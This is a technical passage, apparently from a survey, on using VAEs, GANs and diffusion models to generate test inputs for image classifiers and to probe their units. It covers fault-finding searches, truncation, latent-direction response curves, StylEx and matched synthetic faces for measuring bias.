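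Preliminary experiments convinced Maryam and colleagues that clamping was essential for valid images. Clamping is still a loose restriction because it limits each number separately. Their diffusion codes have 16,384 numbers, so a code drawn from a standard normal distribution has a Euclidean length of about 128. If the limits are ±5, a clamped code can have a length of up to 640, far longer than the codes the generator normally receives.

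The benchmark covered handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and two ImageNet classes, teddy bear and pizza. Each generator supplied 100 starting codes per task. The initial step size was either a ten-thousandth (fine) or a thousandth (coarse) of the range of the generator's codes. The researchers then recruited 364 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each misclassified image to two of them, who either chose a class or marked the image as outside the task's domain. An image counted as valid only if both people chose a class.

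For each step size, the table shows the number of images that the classifier got wrong, the number that people judged valid, and the number that also kept their label.

| Task | Generator | Usable starts (of 100) | Fine step | Coarse step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 4 / 2 / 2 | 99 / 73 / 36 |
| | GAN | 99 | 8 / 6 / 5 | 96 / 67 / 42 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 44 / 20 / 6 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
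| SVHN | VAE | 66 | 33 / 17 / 7 | 66 / 26 / 8 |
| | GAN | 84 | 36 / 11 / 5 | 83 / 30 / 15 |
| | Diffusion | 95 | 66 / 26 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 32 / 17 / 5 | 39 / 12 / 4 |
| | GAN | 69 | 46 / 21 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 78 / 47 / 29 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 14 / 11 / 9 | 14 / 14 / 9 |
| | GAN | 85 | 85 / 63 / 23 | 85 / 71 / 23 |
| | Diffusion | 87 | 86 / 79 / 39 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
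| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 25 / 23 / 21 | 25 / 20 / 15 |
| | GAN | 99 | 87 / 77 / 36 | 99 / 86 / 44 |
| | Diffusion | 73 | 71 / 70 / 65 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

For digits, the small GAN did best with the coarse step, and the diffusion model's extra computation brought little improvement. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the diffusion model was clearly better. Maryam and colleagues report that it preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the figures in their results table are 37 and 5, a factor of about seven.

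Percentages alone would make the VAE look better than it is. With the fine step, it kept the label in 21 of 23 valid pizza images, but only 25 of its 100 starting images were usable. The starting images were reconstructions of real test photographs, and the classifier is right on 75% of ImageNet images overall, so the decoder probably caused most of the losses. Comparing each photograph with its plain reconstruction would measure this directly. With the coarse step, the usable teddy bear images changed class after an average of 1.36 rounds, which suggests that many started close to the decision boundary.

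Some valid images also lost their intended label. With the coarse step, people accepted 82 of the diffusion model's 87 misclassified teddy bear images as real-world objects, but only 46 as teddy bears. The classifier may have been right to change its answer for the 36 that people accepted as objects but not as teddy bears. The coarse step increased the diffusion model's label-preserving images from 29 to 37 on CIFAR-10 but reduced them from 15 to 4 on SVHN.

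A change in Stable Diffusion's guidance scale complicates the comparison. The scale controls how closely the image follows the prompt, and Maryam and colleagues set it to 3.5 for the starting images and 1.4 for the altered ones. Changing the scale alters the image even when the code stays the same, so some of the misclassifications found with the diffusion model, especially with the fine step, may come from the lower setting.

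Weissl and colleagues used gradients instead of random mutation. They attach a trainable copy of parts of the diffusion model to the original and adjust the copy's weights separately for each image, over 2,500 steps, until the classifier assigns a chosen wrong label. A penalty on pixel changes keeps the result close to the starting image. They report 20% to 100% more relevant failures than earlier methods, including Maryam and colleagues' search, in similar running time. Changing weights gives the search more freedom than changing a code, so checking the resulting images by eye is at least as important as it is when changing a code.

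### Truncation

GANs such as StyleGAN offer a simple control over how typical the images are. Truncation pulls each code $w$ towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1$$

At $\psi = 1$ the code is unchanged, and as $\psi$ approaches zero every code produces nearly the same average image. At $\psi = 0.6$, the codes keep 60% of their distance from the average and 36% of their variance.

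*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) measured the effect on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each starting code, the researchers mixed in the code of a rival class and used binary search to find the smallest amount that changed the classifier's prediction. They collected 25 of the resulting images per setting, and two people judged whether each was a valid example of its original class. They defined diversity as the average perceptual distance (LPIPS) between the valid images. In the adaptive setting, the program lowered $\psi$ for each code until the image passed automatic checks.

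| Dataset | Setting | Starting codes used | Valid (of 25) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No truncation | 504 | 11 | 0.194 |
| | $\psi = 0.6$ | 455 | 20 | 0.152 |
| | $\psi = 0.5$ | 448 | 17 | 0.143 |
| | Adaptive | 161 | 15 | 0.252 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No truncation | 431 | 23 | 0.240 |
| | $\psi = 0.6$ | 392 | 24 | 0.166 |
| | $\psi = 0.5$ | 526 | 25 | 0.170 |
| | Adaptive | 169 | 22 | 0.214 |
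| CIFAR-10 | No truncation | 275 | 13 | 0.424 |
| | $\psi = 0.6$ | 158 | 17 | 0.383 |
| | $\psi = 0.5$ | 118 | 16 | 0.338 |
| | Adaptive | 255 | 13 | 0.421 |

Moderate truncation reduced diversity on all three datasets. The gain in validity is less certain. Assuming the sets of 25 are independent, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the rise from 11 to 20 on MNIST and about 0.39 for the rise from 13 to 17 on CIFAR-10. Neither p-value is corrected for picking the best of several settings.

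The study's fault detection rate is the number of valid images divided by the number of starting codes, so it measures how efficiently the search uses those codes. On MNIST, the rate rose from 2.2% without truncation to 4.4% at $\psi = 0.6$ and 9.3% with the adaptive setting. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive setting reached 5.1%, compared with 10.7% at a fixed $\psi = 0.6$.

Merabishvili and colleagues suggest that guidance in diffusion models could be calibrated in the same way, but they did not test this. Truncation has another drawback for researchers who want to characterise a unit. A unit that responds to unusual poses may hardly react to truncated samples, and so look inactive only because the sampling was too narrow.

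### Covering combinations and rare codes

Random sampling repeats common combinations of features and rarely produces unusual ones. To address this, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) adapted a software testing technique in their method CIT4DNN, which builds on a coverage measure that Dola, Dwyer and Soffa defined for VAE codes in *Input Distribution Coverage*. CIT4DNN divides the range of each number in the code into 20 intervals of equal probability. It then chooses codes so that, for any three of the numbers, every feasible combination of intervals occurs at least once.

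The MNIST code in CIT4DNN has nine numbers. Testing every combination of all nine, at 20 values each, would take $20^9$, or 512 billion, images. Covering every combination of values for any three numbers takes at least $20^3 = 8{,}000$ images. CIT4DNN needed only 14,658, because each image covers one combination for each of the 84 possible choices of three numbers. The approach suits short codes, such as those of the study's VAEs, which had between 8 and 30 usable numbers. A Stable Diffusion code with 16,384 numbers has more than 700 billion choices of three.

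The same method can target rare codes, which matter because classifiers tend to fail on inputs that were scarce in training. Dola and colleagues cite as an example the fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot missed the white side of a trailer against a bright sky. They define a code's rarity by its length, which nearly always falls within a narrow band when codes follow a standard normal distribution. Their rarest region lies outside the band that holds 99.99% of codes and inside the one that holds 99.9999%, so a random code lands there about once in 10,000 draws. In an hour, random sampling drew 1.5 billion MNIST codes and covered 88% of the combinations in this region. CIT4DNN covered all of them in 74 seconds with 16,073 codes.

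A "fault" in this study is an image on which two classifiers disagree. At least one of them must be wrong about any such image, so their disagreement rate on real test images can't exceed the sum of their error rates.

| Dataset | Common codes | Rarest codes | Maximum on real test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% | 19.6% | 2.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 24.4% | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| SVHN | 18.6% | 24.6% | 8.3% |

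Disagreement rose for rare codes on all three datasets and on a set of runway images, but stayed at 6% on simulated driving scenes. Even common codes caused more disagreement than real test images could have, so part of the effect must come from the generated images or from the deliberate emphasis on unusual combinations. Dola and colleagues expect that codes too far out in the tails will produce images unlike the training data.

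Rare codes do not always produce odd pictures. A code can be rare because it is unusually long or unusually short, and short codes lie close to the centre, where truncation would put them. The published counts combine long and short codes.

### How far to move from a photograph

When an experiment starts from a real image, the researcher has to choose how far to move its code. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) varied this distance in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, LATTE, encodes a starting image and many "anchor" images from other classes, then moves the starting code some tenths of the way towards each anchor. The generator is a VAE variant that replaces each part of the altered code with the nearest entry in a learned list of 512, which helps keep the decoded image close to the training data.

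Duan and colleagues counted changed predictions and measured how far each image had drifted from its original, using the cosine distance between representations from DINOv2, a separate vision network. Both measures rose between one tenth and five tenths of the way toward the anchor. The number of changed predictions began to level off at three or four tenths, but drift kept growing. On MNIST, it went from about 0.11 at three tenths to 0.29 at five tenths. Beyond halfway, the images looked increasingly like the anchor. The team chose three tenths, where drift was lower than for SINVAD on every dataset they compared (0.066 against 0.093 on ImageNet).

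Their measure of diversity, the number of different wrong classes reached from one starting image, rose and fell with the number of changed predictions, so here too more variety meant less closeness. The drift score cannot show where an image stops belonging to its class, because nobody checked the labels. A 4 that has moved three tenths of the way to a 9 may have a small drift score and still look like a 9. Three tenths is a reasonable starting point, but choosing the right distance for another generator or dataset requires looking at the images.

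### Checks before the classifier is involved

A trial run with the generator alone can show whether it draws the required content correctly, since generators omit some things and draw others wrongly. The benchmark used the classifier under test to filter its starting images. That filter cannot separate bad drawings from the classifier's mistakes, so it also removes the good images on which the classifier fails. It is better to have people label a sample without seeing the prompts. If they find no faults in 100 images, the true fault rate is probably below 3%.

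Variety is harder to judge by eye, but two measures, density and coverage, can help. Both use a separate network to represent the images and draw a neighbourhood around each real one. Density reflects how often generated images fall inside these neighbourhoods, and coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood. High density with low coverage means that the generator keeps producing the same few kinds of realistic picture. Dola and colleagues' best VAE for simulated driving scenes had a coverage of only 0.27, so even sampling its whole latent space would leave most of the real scenes without a close match.

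A newer generator may be less varied. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. The researchers used each model to make 100,000 images of 200 ImageNet classes, then trained classifiers on the images. When the prompts were class names, classifiers trained on images from newer models were less accurate on real photographs, although the newer models followed prompts better. The researchers attribute this partly to a narrow, polished style that covers less of the real data. Detailed captions improved accuracy but made the images more concentrated. The study concerns training data, but a narrow range of images is equally a problem for test inputs. Coverage should be measured with the prompts, guidance and truncation that the experiment will use.

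The computation needed depends heavily on the generator family. The figures below are for ImageNet images on the single graphics card that Maryam and colleagues used. The last column assumes a search that runs to its limit of 6,250 images and generates them one at a time.

| Generator | Training | One image | One full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 42 hours | 0.012 s | 75 seconds |
| GAN | 15 days | 0.021 s | 2 minutes |
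| Stable Diffusion | 30 minutes (fine-tuning) | 1.95 s | 3.4 hours |

Most searches ended sooner, but at these speeds the 73 fine-step pizza searches with Stable Diffusion would still take about 82 hours. Generating 5,000 images from a fixed set of 1,000 codes, with five values of some attribute for each code, would take 2.7 hours. Those images can be reused for every unit in the classifier, whereas the search method needs a new search for each unit.

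## Changing one attribute at a time along latent directions

Generated images that differ in only one attribute can show how a unit responds to that attribute. The researcher finds a latent direction for the attribute, such as age, and moves many starting codes along it in equal steps. If the generated faces get older and nothing else changes, any change in the unit's value is a response to apparent age.

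### Measuring a response curve

Let $z_1, \dots, z_N$ be the starting codes, $v$ a direction of length 1 and $a$ the unit's value. The average change in the unit after a step of size $\alpha$ is

$$R(\alpha) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[a\big(G(z_i+\alpha v)\big) - a\big(G(z_i)\big)\Big]$$

A graph of $R$ against $\alpha$ is a response curve. To make one, the researcher:

1. draws the starting codes and fixes any other random inputs to the generator;
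2. chooses a few equally spaced steps, such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2;
3. generates an image for every combination of code and step, runs the classifier on it and records the units of interest;
4. subtracts each code's value at step 0 and plots the changes, first for each code and then on average.

The subtraction removes differences between the starting faces. The separate curves show responses that an average can hide. If glasses raise a unit's activation by 3 on half of the faces and lower it by 3 on the other half, the average curve is flat. For the classifier's output, the researcher should again plot the class score rather than the probability, which can hardly rise when it is already close to 1.

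Equal steps in the code don't always change the attribute by equal amounts. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* that attributes can change at different rates in different parts of latent space. A sharp bend in a curve for age may therefore mean only that the generator aged the faces abruptly at that point. Plotting the unit's response against people's ratings of age, instead of against $\alpha$, removes this problem.

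### Three ways to find a direction

#### The normal of a separating plane

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, start from the assumption that a flat boundary in latent space separates faces that have an attribute from faces that lack it. If $n$ is the boundary's normal, a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the attribute's score $f$ should grow in proportion to the code's signed distance from the boundary:

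$$f(G(z)) = \lambda\, n^{\top} z, \qquad z' = z + \alpha n \;\Rightarrow\; f(G(z')) = f(G(z)) + \lambda\alpha$$

To find the boundary, Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and scored them with an attribute classifier. They kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a linear support vector machine on 70% of them. This method finds the plane with the widest margin between two groups. For PGGAN, a GAN older than StyleGAN, the planes correctly classified over 95% of the held-out extreme faces and over 75% of the faces outside these two groups, which include ambiguous cases such as middle-aged people.

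The formula also helps in choosing how far to move. If $z$ follows a standard normal distribution, $n^{\top}z$ does too, so about 95% of codes lie within 2 units of the plane and fewer than one in a million lie more than 5 units away. Shen and colleagues found that faces moved too far from the plane no longer looked like the same person. Keeping $n^{\top}z'$ between −3 and 3 is a cautious choice, since 99.7% of sampled codes fall in that range.

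#### Principal components

Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, need no labels to find directions. For StyleGAN, they draw many random codes, map them to W, and compute the directions along which the W codes vary most:

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \operatorname{Var}(v^{\top}w), \qquad w' = w + Vx$$

Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. The columns of $V$ are the components, and $x$ lists how far to move along each. BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet classes, has no W space, so Härkönen and colleagues find the components in the activations of an early layer of the generator. If $x_j$ is sample $j$'s coordinate on one component, least squares gives the matching direction in the space of $z$:

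$$u = \arg\min_u \sum_j \|u\,x_j - z_j\|^2 = \frac{\sum_j x_j z_j}{\sum_j x_j^2}$$

A person then has to look at the edits and name them. Some components mix attributes. In StyleGAN2's faces, the second component turns the head and changes apparent gender, but applying it only to the first three layers gives a fairly pure rotation. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, found that the edits can be highly entangled, and that independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent components, separated attributes better. Neither method uses the classifier, so an attribute that strongly affects the classifier may be hard to find if it accounts for little of the variation in the codes.

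#### Single style coordinates

Wu and colleagues' finding that StyleGAN2's style values are less entangled than its W codes suggests moving one style value at a time. To find the right one, Wu and colleagues collect images that have the attribute and compare their style values with those of generated images in general. For coordinate $u$ of example $e$,

$$\delta_u^e = \frac{s_u^e - \mu_u}{\sigma_u}, \qquad \theta_u = \frac{|\operatorname{mean}_e(\delta_u^e)|}{\operatorname{sd}_e(\delta_u^e)}$$

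where $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation over all generated images. The relevance $\theta_u$ is high if the coordinate is unusual in the same way in every example. If the values of $\delta$ average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the relevance is 4. If they average 2 but have a standard deviation of 4, it is only 0.5.

Wu and colleagues tried this on 26 facial attributes, with 1,000 examples of each, and checked the 30 most relevant coordinates by eye. They found at least one controlling coordinate for 16 attributes, and the top-ranked coordinate worked for 14 of these. In further tests on sideburns, smiles and grey hair, 10 to 30 examples were usually enough. They found no clean single-coordinate control for the other ten, including "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". An attribute like age, which affects the whole face, may require a direction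 that combines many coordinates.

They also compared the three methods on gender, grey hair and lipstick, using edits that changed the target attribute's score by the same amount. Editing single coordinates changed the scores of other attributes least. Like their earlier scores, this comparison covers only attributes that had a classifier.

#### Directions in diffusion models

The same approach is harder to apply to diffusion models. *SCALEX* (2025) attributes this to their many denoising steps and multiple conditioning inputs, and notes that some methods have to recompute the edit at each step and so produce no reusable vector. Instead, *Concept Sliders* (2023) trains a small set of added weights, called a slider, for each attribute from text descriptions or small sets of images. It can also transfer StyleGAN directions to a diffusion model. *SliderSpace* (2025) finds several sliders at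 once from a single prompt. To measure a response curve, a researcher can hold the prompt and starting noise fixed and vary the slider's strength in place of $\alpha$.

### Projecting one direction out of another

Directions for different attributes often overlap. Suppose the normals for age, $n_1$, and glasses, $n_2$, have an inner product of 0.4. Moving a code 3 units along $n_1$ then also moves it 1.2 units towards glasses. Shen and colleagues subtract the overlap:

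$$\tilde n_1 = n_1 - (n_1^{\top} n_2)\,n_2, \qquad n_2^{\top}\tilde n_1 = n_1^{\top}n_2 - n_1^{\top}n_2 = 0$$

Moving along $\tilde n_1$ keeps the code at the same distance from the glasses boundary. The new vector has length $\sqrt{1-0.4^2} \approx 0.917$, so the code has to move 3.27 units instead of 3 for the same gain in age. To hold several attributes constant, the researcher subtracts the projection of $n_1$ onto the space spanned by their normals. Subtracting the overlaps one by one can fail, because removing one may restore another.

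In PGGAN, ageing a face also tended to make it look male, and projecting the gender direction out of the age direction largely stopped this. In StyleGAN's W space, the boundaries for age and glasses were already almost at right angles, so projection hardly changed the age direction and could not remove its known link with glasses.

This can happen because projection holds a linear score constant, but the image depends non-linearly on the code. For example, in a code of two numbers, age might rise with $z_1$ and glasses might appear whenever $z_2 + 0.3z_1^2$ exceeds 1. Because the rule for glasses is the same for $z_1$ and $-z_1$, a plane fitted to codes spread evenly around zero has its normal along $z_2$, at right angles to the age direction. But moving from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$ raises $z_2 + 0.3z_1^2$ from 0 to 1.2, so glasses appear.

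Projection also does nothing to hold unlabelled attributes fixed. Härkönen and colleagues found that making a car sportier put it on an open road, and that turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. Some edits had no visible effect on certain images. The "wrinkles" direction aged adults but barely changed children, so a flat response curve for children's faces would not show how the classifier responds to wrinkles.

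### StylEx: training the generator with the classifier

A generator trained only on photographs may leave out the very detail that a classifier uses. *Explaining in Style* (2021) tackles this with StylEx, a version of StyleGAN2 that learns from the classifier's output as well as from the images. It has four parts:

- The classifier under test, $C$, supplies its output $C(x)$ for each photograph $x$.
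- An encoder, $E$, turns the photograph into a code $w = E(x)$, which makes it possible to edit real images.
- The generator, $G$, takes $w$ and $C(x)$ together, converts them into style coordinates and draws a reconstruction, $x' = G(E(x), C(x))$.
- A discriminator learns to tell the reconstructions from photographs.

The encoder, generator and discriminator learn together. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathcal{L}_{cls}$$

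The first term is the usual GAN loss, and the second is StyleGAN2's standard penalty for uneven changes in the image as the code moves. The third term rewards a faithful reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \|x'-x\|_1 + \mathrm{LPIPS}(x', x) + \|E(x')-E(x)\|_1$$

It compares the two images pixel by pixel, by perceptual distance and by their codes. The fourth term makes the reconstruction keep the classifier's output:

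$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}\big(C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big) = \sum_k C_k(x')\log\frac{C_k(x')}{C_k(x)}$$

If a classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog", but gives the reconstruction 60% and 40%, this term is 0.31. It matters most for small details. A lesion of 10 × 10 pixels covers 0.15% of a 256 × 256 image, so omitting it barely affects the pixel comparison but may reverse the diagnosis. However, any reconstruction that produces the same classifier output satisfies the term, even if the lesion is still missing.

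#### The AttFind search

After training, a search called AttFind looks for the style coordinates that affect the classifier most. To explain a class $y$, it starts with a set of images that the classifier puts in other classes and repeats these steps:

1. For each image and each coordinate not yet chosen, move the coordinate up and down by a set amount, redraw the image and record the change in the score of class $y$.
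2. Average the changes over the images, separately for each coordinate and direction.
3. Ignore any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions.
4. Choose the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
5. Remove every image whose score rose by more than a threshold $t$ with this change, since the chosen coordinate already explains it.

The search ends when it has found the desired number of coordinates or run out of images. An invented example with four images and $t = 1$ shows why step 5 is useful. The entries are increases in the class score.

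| Coordinate | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average, round 1 | Average, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | chosen |
| B | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.43 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The search picks A and removes images 1 and 2. It then picks C, which affects the other two images. If it had kept images 1 and 2, it would have picked B next, which mostly affects the same images as A.

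With 9,088 style coordinates, as in the largest StyleGAN2, step 1 requires 18,176 altered images for each photograph. The changes don't depend on which coordinates the search has already chosen, so they only need to be calculated once. To explain a single photograph, the researcher can rank the coordinates by their individual effects, or add their changes one at a time until the predicted class flips. Replacing the class score with a hidden unit's value would turn AttFind into a search for the attributes that affect that unit.

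#### Tests with people and classifiers

The StylEx researchers tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw two animations of one attribute changing, then chose which of two further animations showed the same attribute, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers also measured how many of 1,000 random images changed class when they altered up to ten coordinates. The baseline applied Wu and colleagues' method for ranking coordinates to an ordinary StyleGAN2. An intermediate condition used AttFind on a generator trained without the classifier.

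| Classifier | Recognised: baseline | Recognised: StylEx | Flipped: baseline | Flipped: AttFind, ordinary training | Flipped: StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 0.783 | 0.96 | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 0.85 | 0.983 | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 0.91 | 0.916 | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 0.65 | 0.933 | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | – | – | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
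| Retinal disease | – | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

For faces, nearly all of the increase in flipped classifications came from the search. An ordinary generator already draws the relevant attributes, but the baseline ranks coordinates by how much they differ between classes, and the top-ranked ones may not be those that change the classifier's output. For leaves and wild cats, the improvement also depended on the special training. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates flipped the classification of only a quarter of the images, while changing 40 flipped 94%.

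The recognition test changed the search and the training together, so it cannot separate their effects. It also tests whether people can identify the main change, which they could do even if other attributes changed too. In another test, participants described each change in a few words, and all of them used the word "glasses" for the coordinate that most affected the age classifier.

The retinal classifier detects diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. When the researchers trained the generator without the classifier, all its images collapsed into the "healthy" class. The generator had not learned to draw signs of the disease, so no coordinate could add or remove them, and the 0% flip rate reflects this failure of the generator. A researcher who saw only flat response curves might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored every visible attribute. With the classifier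 included in training, changing up to ten coordinates flipped its decision on every image, and the top attributes matched known signs of the disease.

Each classifier needs its own generator, and a generator trained to preserve the classifier's output may learn subtle patterns that affect the classifier but mean nothing to a person. The comparison also removed the classifier loss and the classifier's output as an input to the generator at the same time, so it does not show which of them accounts for the improvement on the retinal images.

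#### Medical images and unexpected attributes

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight tasks on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina or outer eye in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. Their version also encourages the reconstruction to produce similar activations inside the classifier to the original image, which should make it better suited to studying hidden units. They ranked coordinates by the share of images in which the prediction moved by more than 0.15, and discarded coordinates that moved predictions in opposite directions on different images. This ranking favours attributes that matter in many images over those with a large effect in a few.

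A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then interpreted the attributes. Some were well-known signs, such as an enlarged heart on an X-ray. Others were side effects of data collection. Underexposure pushed the X-ray classifier towards "abnormal", and eye makeup affected predictions of low haemoglobin. Lang and colleagues treat such findings as hypotheses. Changing the makeup in an image shows that the classifier responds to the edit, but not why makeup and haemoglobin are related in the data.

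### Directions of falling accuracy

Gradients are a quicker way to rank style coordinates. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, averaged the gradient of the true class's output with respect to each coordinate over many generated digits. One backward pass per image covers every coordinate, whereas AttFind redraws the image twice per coordinate. However, a gradient measures the effect of only very small changes, and positive and negative gradients can cancel out in the average.

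One experiment used MNIST digits, half of them blurred and noisy, and a classifier that was right 97% of the time. It started from an average digit and changed one influential latent coordinate until the probability of the true class fell to 0.5. Changing some coordinates added noise, while changing others bent the strokes, hid part of the digit or made it fainter. Accuracy fell faster with distance for a classifier trained only on clean digits, and it fell faster for 3s and 9s than for 0s and 7s. Many of the altered 3s had turned into an 8, a 1 or a 5, so some of the failures were not classifier errors.

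### Matched faces for measuring bias

Latent directions can also separate attributes that tend to occur together in photographs. Suppose a gender classifier misclassifies 20% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. If 70% of the dark-skinned women in a test set have short hair, but only 10% of the light-skinned women do, the error rates will be 14.6% for dark-skinned women and 3.8% for light-skinned women. Skin tone will seem to affect the classifier's errors, although the difference is due entirely to hair length.

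Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, built sets of synthetic faces varying one attribute at a time. To find the latent directions, they generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2 and had people rate their attributes, because a classifier's own biases would have shaped the directions. They used the ratings to fit a plane in the latent space for each attribute, then made the resulting directions orthogonal to each other. Before this last step, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.

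Each set of faces, which the researchers call a transect, begins with a random code. A program repeatedly projects the code onto each plane in turn until all the chosen attributes are neutral. It then moves the code by fixed amounts along each direction. In the main experiment, each transect had eight matched faces, one for each combination of two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders. The researchers made 1,000 transects, or 8,000 faces.

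Five people rated each image on eight scales, including realism. The 520,000 ratings for the two sets of images cost about $6,200, at 1.2 cents each. The researchers used these ratings as the ground truth because a face that the generator was supposed to make female sometimes looked male to people. After they removed unrealistic faces, ambiguous faces and children, 5,335 images remained.

They tested two ResNet-50 gender classifiers, each trained on a different set of faces, and fitted a logistic regression to the errors:

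$$\log\frac{P(\text{error})}{1-P(\text{error})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Each $x_j$ is 1 if the face has attribute $j$ and 0 if it does not. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds of an error by 2.72, which would raise an error rate of 5% to 12.5%. The regression adjusts for attributes that still vary together, if people rated them and the formula fits.

On ordinary photographs of members of parliament from six countries, both classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as had three commercial systems in an earlier study. On the synthetic faces, skin tone had a negligible effect on the error rate, but gender, hair length, facial hair, makeup and age all changed it. Errors were more common for women with short hair. The photographs included almost no light-skinned women with short hair, so testing on them could not separate the effect of hair length from that of skin tone.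 The results on photographs suggest adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas those on synthetic faces suggest adding more short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone.

The evidence that hair length matters is stronger than the evidence that skin tone does not. After the images had been rated, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that changing a dark-skinned man into a woman often added earrings. If the classifiers associate earrings with women, this would have made errors on dark-skinned women less likely and could have hidden an effect of skin tone. Lengthening men's hair often added a beard, which may explain why long hair did not increase errors for men. The researchers also did not run the commercial systems on the synthetic faces, so the study does not refute the earlier finding about those systems.

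#### From gender to identity

Liang and colleagues extended the method to face recognition, where the task is to determine whether two pictures show the same person. They used each of 100 starting codes to make a male and a female version of a White, a Black and an East Asian face. Varying the pose, lighting, age and expression of these 600 faces gave 10,200 images. They replaced everything except the head with white so that the background would not affect the results.

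Synthetic faces don't depict real people, so people have to judge whether two images show the same person. The researchers had nine people rate each of 48,000 image pairs. They dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings, averaged the other five and applied a threshold to decide whether the pair counted as a match. The ratings did not differ statistically between demographic groups, which is some evidence that the edits preserved identity equally well in all of them.

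All three recognition models made the fewest errors on White faces, and one did markedly worse on Black women. Changes in pose and expression affected the models more than changes in age and lighting. These findings do not contradict the 2020 result, because telling two people apart is a different task from classifying gender. One step was weaker than before because a classifier, rather than people, supplied the race and gender labels used to find the directions, although people later checked the finished faces. Liang and colleagues warn that raters may have relied on nearly identical hairstyles to match faces, but removing the hair gave similar trends.

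#### Newer uses of matched faces

Researchers have since applied matched faces to other kinds of model. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) reuses Liang and colleagues' images, under the name CausalFace, to study how a model that links images and text responds to faces. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) tests five detectors of artificial faces on images from both StyleGAN and diffusion models, which helps show whether a bias depends on the generator. The study corrects for running 250 statistical tests. Without a correction, a threshold of 0.01 would produce two or three false findings of bias on average even if no detector were biased.

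*GANDiff-FR* (Reaj, 2025) combines the two kinds of generator, using StyleGAN3 to supply the identity and a diffusion model to control pose, lighting and expression. In a test with 10,000 faces, the share of true matches accepted differed between demographic groups by 2.5% for the recognition system AdaFace and 6.3% for the alternative. Reaj attributes 42% of the remaining bias to lighting. Human reviewers accepted 89% of the faces as realistic, but a face can look realistic even if more than its lighting has changed.

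## Searching for the images that most excite a unit

In activation maximisation, an optimiser searches for an image that makes a unit respond strongly. To keep the image recognisable, the optimiser can change a generator's latent code or prompt instead of the pixels. The researcher then looks at what the image contains, which may be something nobody had thought to test, whereas a latent direction tests an attribute the researcher has already chosen.

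### DGN-AM

An early form of this search is DGN-AM, short for deep generator network activation maximisation, with which Nguyen and colleagues made their lawn mower images in 2016. It looks for the code

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big[\,a(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|\,\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.005$$

In each round, the generator produces the image $G(y)$ and the classifier computes the unit's value $a$. The gradient then passes back through both networks, and the optimiser adjusts the code $y$.

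The generator came from earlier work on reconstructing images from a classifier's activations. Its input is a code made up of the 4,096 activations of fc6, the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. During training, CaffeNet turned each photograph into a code, and the generator produced an image from that code. The generator was trained to match the photograph's pixels, to match its activations in a fixed comparison network, and to produce images that a discriminator could not tell from photographs.

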